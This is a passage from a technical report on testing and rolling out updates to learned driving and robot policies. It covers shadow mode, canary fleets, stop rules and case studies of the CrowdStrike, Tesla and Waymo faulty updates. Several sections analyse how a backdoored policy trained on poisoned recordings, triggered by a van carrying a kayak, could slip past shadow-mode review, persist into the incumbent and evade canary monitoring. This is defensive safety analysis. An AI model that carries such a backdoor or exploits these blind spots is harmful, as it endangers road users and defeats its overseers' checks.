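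Gao and colleagues measured this effect in junctions, using garage. When each plan started from the human driver's recorded position, the planned point two seconds ahead lay outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%.

Engineers can move the clip into a simulator to see part of what might have followed a disagreement. *Sim2Val* (2025) replayed two seconds of a real drive and then let the policy drive for eight seconds in closed loop. It did this to relate simulated measurements to real ones, but the same setup would also work for examining disagreements.

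### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Early evidence suggested that a model's error on recorded data can be a poor predictor of how well it drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to drive in a simulated town and saved versions of each during training. They measured how far each version's steering differed from an expert's on recorded data, then let it drive. Among the better half of the versions, steering error on images from a forward camera had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed. (All coefficients cited from this paper are absolute values.) Two models with similar average errors drove very differently, and one crashed in every trial, typically because it got the timing or direction of a turn wrong.

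Adding images from two side-facing cameras raised the correlation to 0.77. These cameras show roughly what the car would see if it were pointing the wrong way, so the test includes situations where the policy has to recover. Shadow mode usually lacks such views because a competent incumbent keeps the vehicle on course.

A better scoring rule also helps. *NAVSIM* takes a four-second plan, simulates the vehicle following it while other traffic repeats its recorded movements, and scores the result as

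PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

The NC term is zero if the vehicle causes a collision with another road user, and the DAC term is zero if it leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. The policy still plans only once, so the test remains open-loop, but the score reflects whether the plan is safe and no longer penalises every departure from the human's path.

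*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage to the test, in which the policy plans again from camera views generated in advance. The views are from positions around where the human driver was after four seconds. Those nearest to where the policy's first plan would have taken it get the most weight. Across 83 planners, the two-stage test predicted closed-loop scores better than a single plan did, while average displacement from the human's path had almost no predictive value.

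*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 simulated routes. It uses a separate set of seven systems to check displacement error.

| Work | Systems compared | Open-loop measure | Correlation with closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Saved versions of 45 models | Steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
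| | | Steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues | 83 planners | Score of a single plan | 0.83 |
| | | Score with the second stage | 0.89 |
| Wang, Jiang and colleagues | 7 systems | Displacement error | −0.36 |
| | 8 systems | NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| | 8 systems | Collision component alone | 0.45 |

The correlation of −0.36 has the expected sign, since a smaller error should accompany better driving, but with only seven systems it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The correlation of 0.90 is statistically significant but also rests on very few systems, and repeating a Bench2Drive run can change a score by about five points. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that Bench2Drive's controller steers towards the target point itself and overrides the model being tested.

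Of the eight systems compared, SafeDrive did best on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, where excessive caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that small delays build up, as when a car that is slightly slow misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. In shadow mode, each slow plan would differ only slightly from the incumbent policy's, and the car would still catch the green light because the incumbent would be driving.

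These results suggest that the distance d is a poor basis for approving a release. Like the measures with the weakest record, it measures displacement, but from the incumbent's plan instead of the human expert's. It is more useful for choosing clips, in which engineers can then score each plan by what it would hit, using the recorded movements of nearby traffic.

The most relevant evidence comes from successive versions of one system. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a driving model and found that versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to do worse in closed loop. The suggested reason is that recorded traffic doesn't react to the vehicle, whereas real traffic does. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) ran six versions of one policy in closed loop in a learned simulator and compared the results with real-vehicle tests. The correlation was 0.88 in absolute value for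 hazardous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. These are the developer's own figures and cover only six versions, but they support following up disagreements found in shadow mode with a closed-loop test.

Open-loop scores can also greatly overstate how well a system drives. Gao and colleagues tested four released models whose NAVSIM plans succeeded in 86–95% of turns. In closed loop, the same models passed 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

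### Robot arms and contact

Shadow mode is harder to use on a robot arm, mainly because touching an object changes the scene abruptly. Suppose the incumbent plans to pick up a mug by its handle and the candidate plans to grasp the rim. These plans differ greatly, but both may work. Once the incumbent has lifted the mug, the candidate's input shows the mug already in the gripper, and its own grasp is no longer possible. The rest of the recording contains almost no information about whether that grasp would have worked.

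A small difference between the two plans can matter more than a large one here too. If the candidate would close the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, it might push the mug over, even though its plan looks nearly identical to the current policy's. In traffic, two versions of a policy often stay in the same lane after a brief disagreement, so the comparison can continue, but once a robot has dropped or moved an object, the scene may no longer be comparable. Force and touch readings also depend on the movement the robot actually makes, so the candidate would have produced different ones.

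The first plan in each attempt gives the fairest comparison because neither policy has touched anything yet. It could show that the candidate plans to reach for the wrong object, or that it responds oddly to a trigger word or to the arm's starting position. Beyond the first plan, a real trial is often more informative than further comparison. Robot operators can put the mug back on the table and let the candidate try, which is much cheaper and safer than the same experiment in traffic.

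### Finding one event among 84,000

The illustrative fleet drives 8.4 million miles during its 14 days in shadow mode. If the candidate disagrees harmlessly with the incumbent once every 100 miles, the fleet uploads 84,000 clips, or 6,000 a day. At one minute per clip, reviewing them all takes 1,400 hours. Twenty people watching clips for seven hours a day would need ten working days.

Suppose the candidate has a backdoor and the fleet meets the trigger once, so there are 84,001 clips instead of 84,000. The extra one can't be detected from the total number of disagreements, because even if harmless disagreements occurred independently at a steady rate, the total would vary by about 290 (the square root of 84,000) from one fortnight to the next. To find the backdoor, someone has to watch that clip and recognise what it shows.

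| Review policy | Clips reviewed | Time at one minute each | Chance of including the triggered clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.2% |
| Random tenth | 8,400 | 140 hours | 10% |
| Largest 1% of differences | 840 | 14 hours | 100% if its difference is that large, otherwise 0% |
| Everything | 84,001 | 1,400 hours | 100% |

Sorting disagreements by size is the most efficient way to find a missed stop, where the plans differ by several metres. It would help much less against a planted response that was small or resembled ordinary caution. Raising the threshold has the same weakness. If it cuts harmless disagreements to one per 1,000 miles, the reviewers have only 8,400 clips to watch, but the vehicle never uploads a triggered difference that falls below the new threshold.

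A reviewer who watches the clip may still miss the backdoor. They would see a stopped van, an incumbent that brakes and a candidate that plans to drive on, which looks like an ordinary perception fault. An engineer might then recreate the scene with a standard simulated van, without the kayak, find that the candidate brakes correctly, and end the investigation. Someone would find the backdoor only by keeping the kayak in the test or searching for other clips that contained one.

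### When a disagreement can expose a backdoor

Shadow mode has an advantage over a fixed test suite because nobody has to know the trigger in advance. If the van with the kayak appears, a clean incumbent brakes, while the candidate's plan continues through the van. Shadow mode can't show what would happen if the candidate acted, but that hardly matters here, since a plan to drive into a stopped vehicle is bad whatever happens next. The fleet records the failure without anyone being hurt.

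This works only if the trigger appears during the shadow period, which may be unlikely if the trigger is rare. The incumbent policy must also respond correctly, and somebody must review the disagreement and recognise the problem. If reviewers watch a random tenth of the clips and always recognise the fault, the fleet would need to meet the trigger 22 times to give reviewers a 90% chance of finding the fault.

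Some triggers may never appear while the incumbent is driving. For instance, a backdoor could depend on a combination of vehicle speed and position that the candidate would reach but the incumbent avoids. Months of shadow mode could then pass without the trigger appearing, even if the candidate would reach it on its first day in control.

The hardest condition for an operator to check is that the incumbent is clean. Suppose poisoned recordings enter the training data in March. The policy trained in April learns the backdoor, spends two weeks in shadow mode without encountering a kayak, and becomes the incumbent. In May, engineers train a new candidate on the same data plus some newer recordings. This time the van appears, and neither version plans to brake. The distance between their plans is close to zero, so the vehicle uploads nothing, and it may hit the van because the incumbent is driving.

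Comparison with the incumbent is therefore most likely to expose the backdoor during the first shadow period after the poisoned data arrive. After that, both versions contain it. Deleting the poisoned recordings may not make the versions differ again, because engineers often start training from the incumbent's weights, and the candidate can inherit the backdoor from them. If retraining does remove the backdoor, the two versions will disagree at the next trigger, but the clip doesn't show which one is at fault. A reviewer who assumes the incumbent is correct might blame the clean candidate for braking.

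Computer security researchers have used a similar comparison for years. *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016) describes research in which two or more versions of a program run in parallel to detect information leaks and attacks. The method depends on an attack affecting the versions differently, but it may affect two policies trained on the same poisoned recordings in the same way.

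An operator could instead compare the candidate with a policy trained on separate data or, if it knows roughly when the poisoned recordings arrived, with a version from before then. A human driver is another useful reference, since poisoned training data don't affect how a person reacts to a kayak. These references would probably disagree with the candidate more often than the incumbent does, for harmless reasons. At five harmless disagreements per 100 miles, the same 14 days would produce 420,000 clips.

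## Canary deployment and staged rollout

Shadow mode doesn't test what happens when a vehicle acts on the candidate's plans, so an operator eventually has to let the candidate drive. A canary deployment limits that first trial to a small part of the fleet. In the illustrative plan, 40 vehicles drive 42,000 miles with the candidate in a week.

Vehicles that receive an update at the same stage form a cohort. Each cohort runs the candidate for a waiting period, here a week, while engineers collect measurements. Before the release begins, the engineers write a stop rule that specifies which results will halt it, such as a 50% rise in hard braking or any injury to which the candidate contributes.

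Operators also stage releases to limit the load on the network. Bhattacharjee and Shi explain that an update with new models and maps can run to gigabytes, so an operator may limit the number of simultaneous downloads. Vehicles also have to be parked with enough charge before they install the update, and a large fleet can take days or weeks to finish. A gradual release does not protect road users if the next group of vehicles gets the update regardless of what happened in the previous group.

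A stop rule also needs someone with the authority to apply it. In *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, Sanghi (2026), an engineer at the industrial-vehicle company Cyngn, warns that operators who don't settle this beforehand will have to do so during an incident. Sanghi recommends setting the measurements, thresholds and observation period for every stage in advance.

### From web services to vehicles

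Canary releases, named after the caged birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas, are standard practice for web services. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes releasing a change to only part of a service for a limited time and checking how well it works there. The rest of the service keeps the old version and acts as the control.

Google gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. Fewer users are affected, but an engineer who watches only the total might miss the fault, so the two versions need to be measured separately. The illustrative fleet also needs separate measurements, because if hard braking doubled in 40 vehicles, the fleet's total would rise by only 1%.

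Google automates much of this work. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It compares measurements such as crash rates and errors between the canary and the control, then returns a pass or a fail. A single failed check fails the whole evaluation. The system needs at least five minutes of data.

Canaries don't catch everything, even in this setting. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, cites an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

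Canary deployment is harder to use on vehicles than on web services, mainly because nobody can undo a collision the way a user can retry a failed web request. Google counts failures during a canary against an "error budget", the amount of unavailability that a service can tolerate, but its calculation excludes incidents such as data leaks. A vehicle crash is more like a data leak than a slow page, so a candidate update should pass its simulations and shadow period before the canary begins, so that engineers expect the canary to be uneventful.

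Canaries in a vehicle fleet also produce evidence slowly. A busy web service handles a large sample of requests in minutes, whereas 40 vehicles drive 6,000 miles a day and most of those miles are easy. Waiting for enough evidence limits how often an operator can release. Google advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping ones contaminate each other's results, and notes that a team releasing daily can't hold each canary for a week. A robot fleet that loads a new policy every few minutes would have to test only some of its policies or release much less often.

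### Choosing the canary vehicles

The canary has to resemble the fleet in the ways that affect driving. If all 40 vehicles work in Phoenix in June, the week may include no rain. A cohort spread across the fleet's cities is better, but it still gets little exposure to any particular condition. Suppose 5% of the fleet's miles are on wet roads at night. A representative canary would drive 2,100 such miles and, at one hard-braking event per 1,000 miles, record about two events, so even a doubling of the rate would be very hard to detect.

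Engineers can assign more vehicles to the difficult condition, or they can restrict the candidate to conditions where it has already gone through a canary deployment. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend turning on a new end-to-end driving model gradually by city, weather or time of day. For example, the candidate might drive on dry afternoons while the incumbent continues to drive at night.

Hardware also affects which vehicles belong in the canary. Sanghi describes a common fault in which a change works correctly but needs more computing time than the old version. Vehicles with spare capacity run it without trouble, while those with a slower computer begin to lose sensor data or restart. If a tenth of the fleet has the older computer, a representative canary of 40 vehicles contains only four such vehicles, so an operator might reasonably include ten or more. Restart rates and processing times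 would then expose the problem before it affected driving.

Google notes that performance faults typically appear under heavy load, so a team that releases an update at a quiet hour may miss them. For a driverless taxi, heavy load might mean a downtown junction at rush hour, with dozens of pedestrians to track.

Putting safety drivers in the canary vehicles reduces the danger, but it also makes the crash count less informative, because a good driver takes over before a crash. Takeovers then become the main measure. Some prevent a collision and others are merely cautious, and engineers can partly tell them apart by simulating what would have happened without the takeover. Engineers also learn little from a supervised stage about how a vehicle copes when it gets stuck with nobody on board, so an operator that runs driverless vehicles needs a driverless stage as well.

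The vehicles that install an update first are unlikely to be typical. They may be the ones that return to the depot early or park where the signal is good. Drawing the 40 vehicles at random within each city and hardware type avoids this bias, provided the operator records which of them installed the candidate and when.

### Comparing with vehicles that drive at the same time

Google considers it risky to compare this week with last week, the simplest comparison, because so much else changes with time. Suppose a storm raises hard braking by 30% across the city. The canary would record about 55 events instead of 42, and an engineer comparing weeks could easily attribute the increase to the candidate, even though vehicles still on the incumbent would show the same 30% increase.

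The remaining 3,960 vehicles can serve as this control group. They drive about 4.2 million miles during the week, so their average has very little random error. It may still be a poor baseline, because a canary that works mostly downtown would look worse than a fleet that spends half its time in the suburbs. Engineers should compare vehicles in the same districts at the same hours, even though this shrinks the control group.

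The time window for metrics also has to match the canary period. If a dashboard averages hard braking over 28 days, then one week after the update, three quarters of the days in a canary vehicle's average are from before the update.

Canary and control vehicles also share the road. A canary vehicle that stops in a junction may force several vehicles running the incumbent version to brake behind it, which makes both groups look worse and narrows the difference between them. For this reason Google recommends checking absolute limits alongside the comparison. An absolute limit also gives some protection against a fault that both versions contain, such as a backdoor that has already reached the incumbent. Davidovič and Beyer say that their system tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control.

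Because crashes are rare, engineers rely on leading indicators, which are events that happen much more often and tend to precede harm. Hard braking, sharp swerves, takeovers, unplanned stops and short times to collision are candidates. Unexpected braking, which was part of Tesla's 2021 recall, can itself cause a rear-end collision. Google suggests choosing perhaps a dozen measures at most, since each one needs a sensible threshold and adds another source of false alarms.

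Hard-braking figures can be misleading whether they rise or fall. A more cautious policy may brake harder, as in the Waymo regression that engineers decided to accept. A policy that has stopped reacting to some hazard will brake less, so its figures may improve until it causes a collision. A stop rule should therefore respond to unexplained falls as well as rises, and a measure such as time to collision helps to show whether less braking means safer driving.

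### What 42,000 miles can show

Suppose the fleet usually brakes hard once every 1,000 miles. Over 42,000 miles, the canary should record about 42 events, or 84 if the candidate update doubles the rate. If events are independent, a count that averages 42 has a standard deviation of √42, about 6.5, so 84 is far outside the normal range. A stop rule that halts the release at 63 events would catch a doubling more than 99% of the time and halt only about 0.15% of harmless candidates.

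The same rule usually misses smaller changes. If the candidate brakes hard 20% more often, the expected count is 50, and the count reaches 63 only about 5% of the time. The next stage has ten times the miles, so an equally strict rule would detect the same increase more than 80% of the time, which is a good reason to keep measuring after the canary has passed.

Injury crashes, however, are too rare for the canary to detect an increase reliably. If they usually happen once per million miles and the candidate makes them ten times as common, the expected number during the canary is still only 0.42. The probability of seeing none is e^(−0.42), so about 66% of canaries with this candidate would finish without an injury crash.

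| Stage | Hard-braking events expected: usual rate / doubled | Injury crashes expected: usual rate / tenfold | Chance of no injury crash at the tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 vehicles for a week | 42 / 84 | 0.042 / 0.42 | 66% |
| 400 vehicles for a week | 420 / 840 | 0.42 / 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 4,000 vehicles for a day | 600 / 1,200 | 0.6 / 6 | 0.2% |

A week without an injury crash is only weak evidence that the candidate is safe. An engineer who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the candidate is ten times as dangerous as the incumbent should lower that estimate only to about 0.7%. To rule out a tenfold increase with 95% confidence from crashes alone, the candidate would have to drive about 300,000 miles without an injury crash, which would take 40 vehicles 50 days. Even a candidate no worse than the incumbent would have an injury crash over that distance about a quarter of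 the time.

The 400-vehicle stage would very probably reveal the tenfold increase, but only through crashes that injure people. At the tenfold rate, the first injury crash comes after 100,000 miles on average, which 400 vehicles drive in less than two days. If the operator halts the release then, the number of injuries stays small, whereas the whole fleet would average six injury crashes a day.

These figures apply only if the candidate is worse throughout ordinary driving, so they don't cover a backdoor whose trigger an attacker withholds until every vehicle has the update.

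Robot arms can produce evidence much faster. Two arms that each attempt one package a minute make 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, expected failures rise from 48 to 96, so engineers could detect in a day a problem that might take a week to detect in a vehicle fleet. Longer tasks need a longer canary. Google advises running a canary for at least one complete unit of work, which for a tea-brewing robot means the whole task.

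### Checking every day

Engineers will check the results before the end of the week, as they should to catch safety problems. But frequent checks create false alarms. Suppose they track 12 measures and test each day's figures separately for seven days, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test. If the 84 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 99%, and operators will soon start to ignore the alarms.

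They could divide the permitted 5% error among the 84 tests, which keeps the total below 5%. The STEP method for comparing robot policies similarly divides its permitted error between trials. However, a test that uses only one day's data has few events to analyze, because only six hard-braking events a day are expected in the canary group.

A running total makes better use of the data. One method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To look for a doubling, engineers calculate

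L = 2ⁿ e^(−m),

where n is the number of events so far and m is the number expected at the usual rate. L measures how much more likely the observed count is under a doubled rate than under the usual one. If they halt the release when L reaches 1,000, a harmless candidate has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever being stopped, however often they check.

After three days the canary would be expected to have recorded 18 events. If it has recorded 36, L is about 1,050 and the release halts, four days before the waiting period ends. For injury crashes at a tenfold rate, the formula becomes L = 10ⁿ e^(−9m), and one injury crash by the end of the week brings L to only about 7. A serious crash should therefore halt the release even though L is below 1,000, while engineers reconstruct the crash and work out whether the candidate was responsible.

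The calculation assumes that events are independent and that the usual rate is known, and the control group helps to estimate that rate. Real events cluster, so false alarms will be more common than the formula implies. For example, badly marked roadworks can make every passing vehicle brake hard. Records of earlier, harmless releases show the variation more realistically, and Google also suggests using past canaries to set the parameters of new ones.

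People can also defeat a good test by repeating it. Google's automated system learns what normal results look like, and Davidovič and Beyer warn that if a user keeps retrying a dangerous change, the system will eventually accept the change's behaviour as normal. Even without automation, a manager who restarts a halted release gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck, so an operator should require an explanation of the first failure before allowing a second attempt.

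### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that runs deep inside customers' computers and looks for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company sent Windows machines a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. The resulting crashes grounded flights and interrupted hospital care.

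CrowdStrike had two kinds of update and staged only one. New versions of the sensor software went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was Rapid Response Content, a file of configuration data that set what the existing software looked for. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such updates a day. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that they went "to all customers in one session".

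CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying mistake to sensor version 7.11, released in February. One feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the test files and the four updates in March and April all used a wildcard for the twenty-first input, which accepts any value. One of the July updates required a specific value instead, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

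A canary would probably have contained the July failure, since the crash came as soon as the computer handled a relevant event. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines it eventually reached and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have been exposed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike's February software had gone through a staged release, but nobody noticed the mistake. A longer waiting period would not have helped, because no file in use at the time required a specific value for the twenty-first input. This is the more worrying problem for a driving fleet, because staged release works well for faults that appear soon after installation but can give false confidence about faults that depend on a condition that has not yet occurred. CrowdStrike's mistake was accidental and did not involve a learned model, but a backdoor in such a model would pass through the early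 stages in much the same way.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike added a canary and deployment rings for Rapid Response Content, with a waiting period after each promotion and a rollback if problems appeared. It also corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the software reading past the end of the list, and wrote automated tests that use a specific value for every field. These last changes address the cause, while staging reduces the number of machines a similar mistake can reach.

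Customers gained more control over when updates arrive. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that they can now lock a system to a particular content version, and that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and enter a safe mode. That would have been useful in July 2024, when withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but staff initially had to repair affected computers by hand. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of Windows sensors back online.

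According to a statement at the House hearing, another security company, Symantec, caused similar crashes in 2007 and then began releasing updates incrementally.

Meyers pointed out that customers who delay an update lack the latest information about threats. Similarly, when a vehicle update fixes a known hazard, the rest of the fleet keeps the old fault during the canary stage. A shorter canary stage may be justified for an urgent and narrow fix, but skipping it altogether would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

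### Regulations and standards for updates

The main international rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), usually called R156, which came into force on 22 January 2021. It covers the approval of vehicles with regard to software updates and the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking, delivering and recording updates. The edition adopted by the Gulf states' standards organisation, GSO (2024), applies to six vehicle categories, including cars, lorries, trailers and tractors, so it doesn't cover warehouse robot arms. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, so R156 doesn't govern driverless taxis there.

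ISO 24089, an international standard from 2023, covers the engineering of vehicle software updates. Sanghi, an engineer writing in a trade magazine, describes it as guidance on engineering and governance, and says that neither ISO 24089 nor R156 mandates a particular rollout pattern. Sanghi thinks staging makes it easier to show an auditor that a company controls its releases and can correct them, which fits the emphasis of both documents on process. China has a separate mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024.

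*UN R156*, from the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, records that the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations adopted a document amending R156, with 42 votes in favour and none against. Related papers refer to a new "01 series" of requirements, which may require manufacturers to change their management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May 2026 France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed further amendments to R156 and to R155, its companion regulation on cybersecurity, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*.

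Non-binding guidance explains how a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits. GlobalAutoRegs lists its subjects as documentation, security, safeguards for wireless updates, notices to users and the effect of an update on the vehicle's legal compliance. The list does not include testing for manipulated training data, so a company could have its records, signatures and notices in order and still deliver a backdoored policy.

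## Two faulty updates that reached the road: Tesla in 2021 and Waymo in 2025

Tesla and Waymo have each released an update that made vehicles behave wrongly on public roads. Both companies traced the fault to a change in their own software, not an attack, and described it in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Both sent out a corrected version over the air, so no vehicle had to go to a workshop. Tesla had its fault under control within a day of the first complaints, while Waymo needed eight weeks to correct every vehicle.

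### Tesla's false braking

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released firmware 2021.36.5.2 to customers with early access to its Full Self-Driving beta. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), one of two onboard chips sleeps to save power while a car waits in Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode. After the update, communication between the chips could fail as the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on the chip that had been asleep then ran less consistently and could report a negative velocity for another vehicle nearby. Some cars sounded collision warnings or braked when there was no danger.

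Customers began reporting this the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it disabled collision warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably, knew its cause and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday 25 October. When Tesla filed its report four days later, all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars had the corrected software. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

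Some drivers went without automatic braking until the correction arrived, which was probably a reasonable tradeoff to stop cars from braking unexpectedly in traffic. The beta group worked as a canary, since the faulty version never reached Tesla's other customers. But the group was large, and Tesla describes no smaller stage within it. Sending the update to 1% of the group first would have exposed about 117 cars. Training data played no part in this fault, so the case is evidence about how releases fail and how quickly a company can react, but not about corrupted learning.

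### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, other drivers generally have to wait until children have finished getting on or off. Waymo's vehicles have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a vehicle waiting for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus was still showing its stop signals. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

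The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault occurred on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo detected it through field monitoring. In October, engineers analysing a rise in such events identified the behaviour and developed a fix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and the company rolled it out in steps between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to recall the 3,067 affected vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

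| | Tesla, 2021 | Waymo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the fault | Communication between two chips | A new way of predicting other road users |
| Result on the road | False warnings and braking | Driving on past a stopped school bus |
| First known sign | The morning after release | About a week after broad deployment |
| From first sign to first corrected vehicles | 1 day | 44 days |
| From first sign to (nearly) all vehicles corrected | 5 days at most | 56 days |
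| Vehicles in the recall | 11,704 | 3,067 |

Waymo's fault was a regression caused by combining a new prediction method with an older courtesy feature, and that made it easy to miss in testing. A simulated bus with its stop arm out might not have exposed it, because the software also had to determine that the vehicle was blocking somebody. Waymo does not say in the filing whether it tested the August release on stopped school buses.

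### Why one fault surfaced overnight

Tesla's fault depended on owners parking their cars and waking them again, which happens so routinely that a group of more than 11,000 cars could run into the faulty sequence many times in one night. Waymo's fault occurred only when a vehicle met a school bus stopped for children, which happens only at certain hours on school days, and then misjudged its own position.

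NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the agency's investigation, puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, twelve citations in 50 days is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Citations understate the problem, since a camera or an officer has to catch the vehicle. But even if the real events were ten times as common, the 42,000-mile canary in the illustrative plan would have about a 70% chance of finishing without one. Waymo's experience fits this estimate. Almost four weeks passed between the date of the August release and its broad deployment, and Waymo attributes no event from that period to the fault.

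The Tesla fault was also obvious to the driver, because the car chimed, displayed a message and braked. A driverless taxi has no driver to report a fault, and a passenger looking at a phone may not notice that the car has pulled away from a bus too early.

Even the bus drivers in Austin, Texas, had not reported any violations. The school district found them only when it reviewed footage from its buses' cameras, an assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had started looking because of an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA learned of that incident from the media and opened its investigation on 17 October. The Atlanta incident took place on 22 September, the same date as Waymo's first known event, but neither document links the two.

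Fleet monitoring has a similar difficulty. Software can count emergency braking events, and a sudden rise would stand out on a dashboard. A vehicle that gently pulls away from a school bus produces no hard braking and no near miss, so the usual leading indicators barely change. To detect it automatically, someone has to write a check that compares the stop arm's position with the vehicle's movement. To Waymo's credit, its monitoring found the September event and later a rise in the rate, but the company did not decide to send out a fix until 38 days after that first event.

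Shadow mode could in principle have caught the regression before release. When a vehicle has stopped for a bus, the incumbent might plan to stay where it is while the candidate plans to pull away at 2 metres per second squared. Over three seconds the two plans would differ by 4.7 metres on average, above the 3-metre threshold used earlier, so the vehicle would upload a clip. If the candidate pulled away at half that rate, the difference would be only 2.3 metres and the vehicle would upload nothing. Even after an upload, a reviewer would have to notice the bus in the clip.

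### Violations after the fix

Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyers replied with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), which counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a vehicle drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while its buses were running. Waymo refused. In a 2026 recall over closed construction zones, however, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA.

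Those five violations are weaker evidence of a failed fix than they seem, because some or all of the five vehicles may still have been running the old software. The rollout lasted until 17 November, and the 19 videos cover 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The violations do show that Waymo's letter was premature if the district understood it to mean that every vehicle was fixed.

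Later violations are harder to explain this way. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including three in December and one on 12 January. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a joint test in early December, for which the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Waymo brought two vehicles and collected data on the buses' light patterns. The district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed.

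The violation of 12 January had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues recommendations but does not regulate. An empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for a bus that was loading students. Three cars passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo vehicle then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's driverless cars. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

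According to this account, the vehicle stopped correctly and sent the right query, but a person answered it incorrectly. If so, the incident was not simply a return of the August fault. It still matters because a policy that acts on remote answers can fail when an answer is wrong, as well as when its own predictions are wrong. The NTSB released the account on 3 March 2026, describes it as subject to change, and does not determine a probable cause in it.

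In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the 2025 remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is a serious concern, but NHTSA has not yet determined whether the remedy was inadequate or what caused the later incidents. Most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped, because only about two months separated the broad deployment of the faulty release from the end of the rollout of the fix, and the period since then is much longer. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026, though the schools' summer holidays account for part of that time.

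### The dispute over validation

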